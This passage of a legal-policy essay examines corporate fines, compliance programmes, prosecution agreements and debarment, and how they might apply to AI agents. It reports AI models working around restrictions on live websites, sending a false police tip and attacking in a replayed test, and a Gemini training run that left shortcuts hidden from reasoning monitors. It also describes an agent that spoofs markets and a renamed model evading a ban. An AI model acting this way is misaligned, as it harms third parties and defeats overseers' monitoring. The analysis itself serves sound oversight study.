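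- **Senior involvement** adds up to 5 points if managers took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. The increase depends on size, from 1 point for a company with 10 employees to 5 points for one with 5,000.
- **A bad record** adds 1 or 2 points for similar misconduct in the previous ten years. Violating a court order also adds 1 or 2 points, and obstructing justice adds 3.
- **An effective compliance programme** takes off 3 points.
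- **Self-reporting** takes off 5 points if the company also cooperates and accepts responsibility. A company that cooperates and accepts responsibility only after the authorities find out gets 2 points off.

Suppose human traders, rather than an AI agent, had manipulated the copper market for Northgate, and the firm had gained $10 million. That gain would be the base fine.

| What happened at Northgate | Score | Multiplier | Fine |
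|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 employees. An executive took part. No cooperation. | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 to 4 | $20–40 million |
| 60 employees. An executive took part. No cooperation. | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1.4 to 2.8 | $14–28 million |
| 5,000 employees. An executive took part, but the firm reported itself. | 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 | 1 to 2 | $10–20 million |
| Only junior traders took part. No programme and no cooperation. | 5 | 1 to 2 | $10–20 million |
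| Only junior traders took part. An effective programme missed the crime. | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| Only junior traders took part. An effective programme caught them and the firm reported itself. | 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

The minimum fine in the first row is 40 times the minimum in the last. Northgate would not profit from the crime even in the last row, because the court would also take any of the $10 million that had not gone to victims.

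A company usually cannot get the 3 points for its programme if an executive took part in the crime. It can still get them if the programme detected the crime before outsiders were likely to, the company reported it promptly, the head of compliance could go directly to the board, and nobody running the programme was involved. The restriction is sensible because a programme that executives can overrule is of little use.

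The scoring rules assume that a company's workers and managers are human, since they measure its size in employees and define its agents as individuals. If Northgate had nine employees and 10,000 AI agents, an executive's involvement would add no points, and the fine in the first row would fall to $10–20 million. The Commission treats large companies more harshly partly because further crimes are more likely when their managers tolerate crime. That reason seems to apply just as well to a company with 10,000 AI agents.

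### The directors' duty to monitor

Lower fines give a company a reason to monitor itself, but its directors decide whether it does. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings violations to their attention, partly because the Sentencing Guidelines rewarded such systems. The case involved Caremark, a health care company that had pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors and had paid about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments to doctors, and Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders no money.

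The *Caremark* duty is easy to satisfy. Directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as having no reporting system or ignoring clear warnings from the one they have. Shareholders almost always lost these cases until 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

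*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) argues that a board's duty to monitor the risks most critical to its business now extends to the safety of AI products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager. The paper argues that after such verdicts a technology company's board cannot dismiss harm to users as an ordinary business risk. But the duty "requires attention without specifying conclusions", so a board that hears about a dangerous AI agent every month and decides to keep it running may well have met it.

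The duty also does little for outsiders. It is owed to the company, so shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Dana both owns and manages Skylark, the drone business, so the only shareholder who could sue would also be the defendant. The pedestrian whom the drone injured could not sue for a breach of the duty.

### Deferred prosecution and outside monitors

Many large companies settle before a judge calculates a culpability score. In a deferred prosecution agreement like the one with General Motors, the company admits to a statement of facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, usually over about three years. If it breaks its promises, prosecutors can pursue the charge they have filed and use the company's admissions against it. Companies accept these terms partly because a conviction could shut them out of government contracts. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate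 Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 83 corporate agreements of various kinds with the US Justice Department in 2023 and 104 in 2024.

American judges have little power to reject a deferred prosecution agreement. In the UK, which has used them since 2014, a judge must find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate.

Prosecutors can also require an independent monitor to check the reforms. The company pays the monitor, who is usually a lawyer or former official. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a committee considers the candidates, and one of its members is an ethics official who checks for conflicts of interest.

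In March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, the department adopted a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust offences. It has three parts:

- Prosecutors will not charge a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains and compensate victims.
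- A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but does not qualify for this normally gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years. It has no monitor and pays 50% to 75% less than the minimum fine under the Guidelines.
- In all other cases, prosecutors decide on the terms.

This is generous to companies that report themselves, but keeping quiet can still be cheaper. Suppose Northgate's compliance staff discover that junior traders have manipulated the market. If the firm reports them, it gives up the $10 million gain. If it says nothing, gets caught and then cooperates, it loses the credit for its programme, and its score of 3 means a fine of $6–12 million on top of the $10 million. Prosecutors might take half off the minimum fine, so getting caught could cost from $13 million to $22 million. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if Northgate thinks its chance of being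 caught is above 45% when it expects the maximum fine, or above 77% when it expects half the minimum. Coffee thought the chance was below 10% for some corporate crimes. Real companies also worry about their reputation and about whistleblowers, but a firm staffed mainly by AI agents would have few potential whistleblowers.

The department has also become more reluctant to use monitors. In *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, Galeotti (2025) told prosecutors in its Criminal Division to impose one only when a company cannot be expected to reform without such "heavy-handed intervention". He also told them to limit agreements to three years except in very rare cases, and to review existing ones to see if they could end early. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), the accompanying rules limit monitors'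 costs.

Companies had complained about those costs, and Prentice and Lynch reported for Reuters that some were pressing the department to remove their monitors. The department ended two monitorships at the commodities firm Glencore more than a year early, as Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week. New monitors were already rare, with the department's Fraud Section appointing none in 2024 and one in 2025, according to an article on Mondaq.

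### Whether compliance programmes prevent crime

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), written for the Sentencing Commission, reviews the first 30 years of the rules. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations in that time, and only 11 got points off for an effective compliance programme. Those 11 were 0.5% of the organisations to which judges applied the fine rules, which were roughly half of the total. Only 1.5% got the 5 points off for reporting themselves.

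The Commission's staff suggest that the lack of a compliance programme may contribute to prosecution, since 89.6% of the organisations did not have one. The figures cannot establish this because about 70% of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have formal programmes whether or not they break the law. Large companies with good programmes may also be missing from the data because they avoided prosecution or settled.

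For the same reason, the 11 cases do not prove that programmes fail. But they show that courts have hardly ever granted the sentencing discount, so a company's main reward for having a programme must come earlier, from prosecutors. Prosecutors must judge the programme largely from what the company shows them.

Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that reducing companies' liability when they have compliance programmes leads them to build programmes for show. A court or regulator can easily see a code of conduct, a training record or a hotline, but it is much harder to see whether managers want employees to obey the rules. A company can therefore buy the visible parts cheaply without changing its behaviour. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct.

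Employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened perhaps as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission, because their managers had set sales targets that they could not otherwise meet. The bank had told them in ethics training not to do this. It dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice while keeping the targets for years.

Some companies offend again after settling. Justice Department officials estimated in 2021 that 10% to 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the department before. Grilli and colleagues found a history of misconduct at 20.8% of sentenced organisations, but courts added points for it in only 2.4% of cases under the fine rules. The rules count only recent and similar misconduct, which explains part of the gap.

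Company size may partly explain why these rates look high, since a bank with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to break the law than a bakery does. To test whether settlements work, we would need to compare companies that settled with similar companies that courts convicted. A fair comparison is difficult because prosecutors choose which companies get a settlement.

### Siemens and Boeing

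The German engineering company Siemens had rules against bribery long before police raided its offices in November 2006. Investigators later found about $1.4 billion in bribes. Some managers had approved payments by signing sticky notes, which left no signature on the document.

Siemens had not reported its misconduct before the raid, but it cooperated extensively afterwards. It replaced most of its top management, offered an amnesty to lower-ranking employees who told investigators what they knew, and hired hundreds of compliance staff. In December 2008 it pleaded guilty to American charges over its accounts and internal controls. The Guidelines called for a criminal fine of at least $1.35 billion, but Siemens paid $450 million. Total penalties in the United States and Germany came to about $1.6 billion. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, then monitored the company for four years.

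Some evidence suggests that Siemens changed. In 2013 it told Brazil's competition authority that it had belonged to a cartel in train and metro contracts. That does not prove that its staff had become more honest, since Brazil gives immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. It is also impossible to separate the monitor's effect from that of the new management or the huge penalties. But Siemens shows that a large company can turn a compliance programme that exists only on paper into one that finds wrongdoing.

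Boeing's settlement went much worse. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the federal aviation regulator about software that contributed to both crashes. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines, and to improve its compliance programme. Prosecutors did not require a monitor, partly because they did not think senior managers had been involved.

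In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors ended, a panel with missing retaining bolts blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an effective compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of how the parties planned to choose the monitor.

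In May 2025 the Justice Department, under new leadership, agreed not to prosecute Boeing. The company promised $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending, and agreed to hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge that November at the department's request, although he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability the flying public needed.

A deferred prosecution agreement depends on the threat of prosecution, and in Boeing's case prosecutors did not carry it out even after finding a breach. Boeing is one of only two large makers of airliners and a major defence supplier, so a conviction might have hurt many others. A government that relied heavily on one AI developer's models could find it just as hard to prosecute that developer.

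### Cruise and the false crash report

In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator.

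In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its three-year deferred prosecution agreement required it to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a month later, so the programme never had a proper test.

The charge concerned what people at Cruise told the regulator, so prosecutors did not have to decide whether software can commit a crime. Legislators can use the same approach for AI agents by requiring deployers to report serious incidents truthfully. A company that hides an incident can then be guilty even if the incident itself was not a crime. This works only if people write the reports or know what is in them. If an AI agent had drafted Cruise's report and left out the dragging, and nobody had checked it, prosecutors would again have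 had to find a guilty mind.

### AI developers that police themselves

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

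In one of these incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This was not a criminal case, but the Sentencing Guidelines are still a useful guide. Anthropic disclosed the incidents and took steps to prevent more of them, as the bargain requires. Whether it reported promptly depends on how much of the two months passed before it detected the tip. The Guidelines measure promptness from when a company becomes aware of an offence, so slow detection does not disqualify it from credit for self-reporting. But slow detection does suggest weak monitoring, which matters more for AI agents than for most employees because agents work so fast. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, took less than two days.

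Investigators of AI agents can also repeat an event with one detail changed. Siemens's investigators had no way to test, for example, whether a different bonus would have prevented a bribe in 2005. In a September 2026 follow-up on some earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described editing the record of one incident to give the model, Claude Mythos 5, stronger evidence that the situation was real. The model still attacked, although it recognised that it was now more likely to do real harm. Anthropic published the transcript for others to study. An outside monitor with access to the model could run many such tests.

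Detection is not enough if executives decide what to report. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, OpenAI's systems flagged an account in June 2025 because its user seemed to be planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders only deactivated the account because the case did not meet their internal threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, and seven lawsuits have followed. The danger came from a customer, not an AI agent, but a company could set a similarly high threshold for reporting what its agents do.

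The American government is now asking developers to set up something like compliance programmes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). By 31 December, each company is supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

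The accord resembles a corporate settlement without a charge behind it. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the terms as "police yourselves". The companies may well comply, since they have reputations to protect and many legislators want stricter rules. But the auditors will be working for the companies they audit, as Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, did, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. A government committee that approved the auditors and received their reports directly would reduce the problem.

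### Building compliance into the agent

A compliance programme tries to make people follow rules they might prefer to break. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers instead design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their principals order them. The law has always relied partly on subordinates refusing to commit crimes for their superiors. AI agents that obeyed every order, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", would remove that protection. The paper proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights of their own.

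At Northgate, a law-following agent would have sold its 100 copper contracts without first placing misleading orders for 4,000. Using such an agent would be much better than relying on a human supervisor who has 1.4 seconds to check each decision. It would also prevent the harm, whereas a fine comes only afterwards.

Much of the law is hard for an AI agent to follow mechanically. Whether a large order is spoofing depends on the intent behind it, so a trading agent would have to judge its own plans. An agent that probes a computer may not know whether the owner has agreed to a security test. If an agent refuses whenever the law is unclear, customers may switch to a less scrupulous one. If a model has learned a wrong reading of a statute, every agent built on it will make the same mistake, whereas a thousand employees would probably not all misread the statute the same way.

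A developer also needs a way to tell whether an agent follows the law or only appears to. Google described a version of this problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

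This resembles cosmetic compliance, because in both cases the overseer rewards a visible sign of good behaviour and the sign becomes less reliable. The parallel is otherwise loose. Managers who set up a programme for show usually know that it is for show, but Google's model may not have intended to hide anything, since training may have favoured reasoning that left the shortcuts out. Krawiec's companies also add paperwork to earn credit, while Google's model left out admissions that would have lost it credit.

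The training run is closer to a company that punishes employees for writing about misconduct in their emails. The emails would soon look better, and investigators would lose their best evidence. The Sentencing Guidelines instead encourage disclosure by taking off more points for self-reporting than for anything else. Google cited the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A deployer can apply the same principle by letting its agents report their own violations without penalty and checking those reports against records the agents cannot edit.

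## Debarment, activity bans and loss of licence

If a company fails to police itself, a government can exclude it from public contracts or programmes for a period (debarment), forbid it to do a particular kind of work, or take away its licence. These measures stop the company from acting in one field, so they can work even when no fine it could afford would deter it.

Officials can usually exclude a company without proving a guilty mind, so exclusion is easier to apply to AI agents than criminal law is. A regulator that wanted to keep Northgate's agent out of the copper market would only have to show that the agent was unsafe there.

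### How American debarment works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) governs the debarment of federal contractors. The grounds include a conviction or civil judgment for fraud or bribery, a serious breach of a government contract, and anything else serious enough to cast doubt on whether the company is responsible. *Common Misconceptions about Suspension and Debarment*, published by the ISDC, the committee that coordinates the system, explains that an agency can debar a company without a conviction if a preponderance of the evidence shows misconduct, meaning it more likely than not occurred. An agency that needs to act immediately can suspend a company on weaker evidence while an investigation continues.

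The agency must send the company a notice with its reasons, and the company has 30 days to respond. The company normally cannot win new federal contracts in the meantime.

The official then decides whether the company is "presently responsible", meaning whether the government can trust it now. A company can fail this test without a conviction, and one convicted of bribery may pass if it has dismissed those involved and improved its controls. Once the agency has established grounds for debarment, the company has to show that debarment is unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that exclusion is meant to protect the government, not to punish, and that officials never have to impose it. They can instead sign an agreement that restricts what the company does.

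Debarment should generally last no more than three years, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-4 Period of debarment* (2026). The debarred company's name goes on a public list that executive branch agencies must check before they award a contract. The debarring official can also debar affiliates, meaning companies under common control, if each one gets its own notice and chance to respond. One sign of affiliation is that a company was set up after the debarment with the same managers, owners or main employees.

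### Health programmes, development banks and the UK

Other systems give officials less discretion or share their decisions more widely.

| System | When exclusion follows | Usual length | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal contracts | An official decides that it is necessary. | Up to 3 years | All executive agencies |
| US health programmes | Automatically after certain convictions, such as defrauding Medicare | At least 5 years | Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes |
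| World Bank | After a finding of fraud, corruption or similar misconduct in a project it finances | 3 years, and then until the company meets set conditions | The World Bank and, for bans of more than a year, four other development banks |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | On listed grounds, if the problem is continuing or likely to recur. Some grounds are mandatory. | Up to 5 years | Public bodies covered by the Act |

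Exclusion from health programmes can be much harsher than the criminal sentence. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty, as responsible corporate officers, to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin. The offence did not require them to know about the false claims. They received probation, but the health department later excluded them for 12 years. An appeals court ruled in 2012 that the department could exclude them but had not properly explained the length of the exclusion.

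Automatic exclusion also gives a large company a strong reason to have another entity convicted in its place. CNN reported in 2010 that the drug company Pfizer had done this with a subsidiary created on the day Pfizer's lawyers agreed a plea deal in 2007. The subsidiary, which had never sold a pill, pleaded guilty and was excluded from Medicare, while Pfizer continued selling to the programme. Two years later the same subsidiary pleaded guilty again, over the illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra.

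The World Bank can extend a ban further into a corporate group. In 2013 it debarred a subsidiary of the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin, along with more than 100 affiliates, for up to ten years over a bridge project in Bangladesh. Under a 2010 agreement, the other development banks also enforced the ban. This practice, called cross-debarment, stops a company from switching to another of these lenders, but it also means that any mistake in one bank's decision takes effect at the others.

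The UK's debarment system took effect only in February 2025. Ministers can put a supplier on a central debarment list, and the law lets them consider the conduct of connected persons, including a predecessor company. The government soon announced investigations of seven companies linked to the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, but within months it set the investigations aside to avoid prejudicing the criminal investigation.

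### Who gets excluded

American agencies reported 1,199 debarments in the 2019 fiscal year (Bradley (2021)) and 1,256 in 2020 (Bradley (2022)). The 2019 report also listed 722 suspensions and 1,437 proposed debarments, for a total of 3,358 actions. That total overstates the number of companies and people excluded, because a company that an agency suspends, proposes for debarment and then debars in the same year counts three times (Robbins and Nguyen (2025)).

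Robbins reports 258 exclusions at a group of major agencies in the 2025 fiscal year, counting each excluded party once. That is down from 415 the year before and is the lowest figure in ten years. Agencies now often write to a company about its conduct before they exclude it, which gives it a chance to reform. Staff cuts may also have contributed to the fall. However, the Department of Homeland Security, which the main count leaves out, has slightly increased its exclusions since 2023.

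Agencies exclude small American firms far more often than large ones. This does not prove favouritism, because there are many more small contractors. But large companies can afford the compliance staff and lawyers that help them show present responsibility, and the government may need these companies too much to exclude them.

### BP and suppliers that are hard to replace

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after BP had agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes. BP was a major supplier of fuel to the American military. It could keep its existing contracts and continue drilling under its existing leases, so the suspension did not stop it from doing the kind of work that had led to the disaster.

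The suspension did give the agency leverage. In March 2014 the agency lifted the ban in return for a five-year agreement that covered ethics, safety and corporate governance, with an independent auditor to check compliance. Within a week BP bid successfully for new leases in the Gulf.

Agency heads can waive even a formal exclusion for "compelling reasons", according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). In 2003 the US Air Force suspended Boeing's rocket business because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of a competitor's documents. The Air Force had few other ways to launch satellites, so it granted waivers during the 20-month suspension.

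### Coming back under a new name

An excluded owner can also try to return with a different company. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2009 that some excluded businesses had kept winning federal work by using other identities. Officials sometimes hadn't checked the exclusion list, and sometimes had searched it without finding the exclusion.

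The danger is clearest in road transport, where the government calls companies that re-register to escape a bad safety record "chameleon carriers". In June 2008 regulators ordered the Houston bus company Angel Tours off the road. Its owner was soon operating as Iguala BusMex, and that August one of the new company's buses crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people.

In 2012 the GAO looked for new bus and lorry companies that shared details with an older company and had a motive to hide the connection. It found 1,136 among 2010 applicants, up from 759 in 2005. Of the flagged companies, 18% later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new companies. Some flagged companies were probably innocent, but the difference in crash rates suggests that a simple search for matching details can find dangerous operators.

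### Narrower limits on large firms

A ban on one activity can be easier to impose on a large company than full exclusion, because the rest of its business continues.

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's scandal over accounts opened without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it had held at the end of 2017. The bank could still serve its customers and keep its staff, but the cap would remain until it had improved its governance and risk management. The cap lasted until June 2025, by which time the assets of rival JPMorgan Chase had grown from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion.

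Unlike a fine, the cap cost Wells Fargo more each year that it failed to reform. But it did not work quickly. In December 2022 another regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for mistreating customers with car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, some of it while the cap was in place. A regulator could similarly limit how many AI agents a firm runs until the firm proves it can supervise them.

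The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has banned a company from a specific use of AI. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. In one case staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security purposes for five years. The company closed its last shops in October 2025, while the ban was still in force. The ban applied only to Rite Aid, so other shops could go on using similar systems.

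The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, the owner of the photo app Ever, trained facial recognition on users' pictures without proper consent and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC required it to delete the pictures and the models developed with them. Everalbum had by then closed the app and begun trading as Paravision, so the order listed all of its names. Deletion takes away what a company gained from the data, but a regulator cannot easily confirm that no copy survives.

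In October 2023, after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits to run cars without a human driver. The suspension covered the whole fleet of AI drivers rather than a single car, since all the cars ran on the same software. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An official who can exclude a company without a trial can use that power to win a dispute with it. Two lawsuits concern whether this happened to Anthropic.

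The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual restrictions on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to provide its services.

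Anthropic did not agree. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) noted that the government could have used ordinary debarment but did not appear to be doing so. Debarment would have given Anthropic written reasons and a chance to respond before a final decision. The formal supply chain risk label was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Mayer Brown (2026) advised contractors that the relevant clauses covered only certain defence contracts, and the government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider boycott.

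Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. In a four-page memo containing its whole rationale, the government warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence was that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" to a contract.

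In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform some military tasks, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The California ruling remains in effect, but the department can still remove Claude from its systems.

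On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case.

The department was free to decline the supplier's terms and buy from somebody else, and an army has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order. But a supplier that says openly what its product will not do is different from a saboteur. The argument that the model is unpredictable is also very broad. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The government conceded in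 California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. If opacity is enough to justify exclusion, officials could exclude any developer they disliked.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the department. This may also harm safety, because a developer that is a contractor might hesitate to say publicly that its model is not reliable enough for a particular use.

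### Choosing what to exclude

The Pentagon excluded a developer and all its models. A regulator dealing with a harmful AI agent could impose a narrower exclusion, although the counting problem makes some narrower exclusions hard to enforce.

| Target of the ban | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | That copy | A new copy has the same flaw. |
| A model version | Every agent built on that version | It also stops safe uses, and slight retraining creates a new version. |
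| The deployer | That firm's use of agents | Another firm can deploy the same model. |
| The developer | All of its models | It removes safe models and may leave customers without a supplier. |

A ban should target whatever caused the harm. If a firm gave a sound model reckless instructions, the regulator should restrict the firm. If every copy of a model version has the same defect, the regulator is justified in banning that version, even for deployers who have done nothing wrong, just as an aviation authority grounds every aircraft of a faulty type. Banning the developer makes sense only if it keeps releasing dangerous models or hides their faults.

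### When a retrained model counts as new

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a debarred company can ask for its debarment to end early because of a "bona fide change in ownership or management". A developer could make a similar argument for a retrained model, since the weights that produced the bad behaviour have changed.

How much a model has changed is a poor test of whether a fault is gone, because a small adjustment can fix the fault and extensive retraining can leave it in place. A model can also inherit a fault from another model's output. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could acquire another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, when both had started from the same base model.

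Adapting the test of present responsibility would be better. Any model retrained from a barred one, or trained on its output, would also be barred until the developer showed that the fault was gone. The developer should have to prove this because it has the training records and can run the tests.

Showing that the new model cheats less than the old one would take a lot of testing. Suppose the old model cheated in one trade out of every 1,000. The new one would have to complete about 3,000 realistic test trades without cheating before an examiner could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. A few dozen clean tests would be little evidence, since an agent making 20,000 trades a day at the old rate would cheat about 20 times a day. The examiner would also have to vary the tests, in case the model had learned only to avoid the original trick or to behave well when it recognised a test.

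### Credentials that a regulator can revoke

A list of barred names is little use against software that anybody can rename. Arbel and colleagues propose digital certificates for companies run by AI. A contract, loan application or transfer of assets would have no legal effect unless it carried the company's certificate.

A regulator could use the same method to enforce a ban. It would issue each trading agent a credential tied to a model version, a deployer and a permitted activity. The exchange would check the credential with every order and reject the order if the regulator had revoked the credential. The regulator could also withdraw one permission and leave the others, so an agent barred from trading could still write reports.

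The Hugging Face break-in showed that speed matters when enforcing a ban. If an exchange checked credentials only once a day, a barred agent could take thousands of actions before anyone stopped it, so the exchange should check them continuously or accept only credentials that expire within minutes.

Credentials work only where somebody has a reason to check them. American health programmes give hospitals a reason by penalising those that employ excluded people, and legislators could similarly penalise exchanges and banks that deal with barred agents. But an agent that breaks into a computer does not have to present a credential, so revoking its credential would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. A credential also does not prove which model is running behind it, so the regulator would need inspections or secure hardware that reports what software it has loaded.

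### A barred model with a new name

Suppose a regulator bars Northgate's agent from futures trading for three years after it misled the copper market. The agent runs on Heron 2, a model that anyone can download. Northgate's owner registers a new company called Eastgate, trains a copy of Heron 2 for one more day, renames it Egret 1 and applies for a credential.

Searching the list for "Eastgate" or "Egret 1" finds nothing. Searching by digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file, also fails, because changing one number in the model produces a completely different code. But a day's training usually changes most of the numbers only slightly, so an examiner who compared the two files directly could probably see that Egret came from Heron. Eastgate would also be an affiliate of Northgate because they share an owner, unless the owner had registered Eastgate in a friend's name.

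The examiner then puts Egret in a simulated copper market where misleading orders would be profitable. If Egret places such orders, it stays barred. If it does not, Eastgate still has to show, with enough varied tests, that the extra day of training fixed the fault.

The examiner should also test the original Heron 2 without Northgate's instructions, because other people use it. A farmers' co-operative, for example, might use it to protect its members against falling grain prices. If Heron misleads the market even under the co-operative's cautious instructions, the regulator should bar the model until someone fixes it. If it does so only when told to make as much money as possible, the co-operative can keep using it and the ban should apply to Northgate and its owner.

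The owner might give up on the credential and pay a human trader to enter Egret's orders by hand. The exchange might not notice for some time, but the owner and perhaps the trader would be knowingly breaking a ban, so prosecutors would then have a human with a guilty mind.

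## Proposals for AI-run companies and AI legal persons

Fines, insurance requirements and bans mostly fall on a human or a company behind an AI agent. Several proposals would give agents a legal body to act through. People often call all of them "AI personhood", but they contain three separate ideas. Take Skylark, the drone business that Dana owns and an AI agent runs:

- The agent could be a legal person in its own right. It would own the drones, sign the contracts and be the defendant when a drone hit somebody.
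- Skylark could be the legal person, with the agent running it and Dana owning it.
- Skylark could be the legal person, with the agent running it and nobody owning it. The profits would stay in the company for the agent to spend.

As Skylark's owner, Dana might have to pay an injured pedestrian, at least in some circumstances. If the agent owned the drones, or if Skylark had no owner, the pedestrian might have only the developer left to sue once the agent's or Skylark's money ran out.

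### Early proposals

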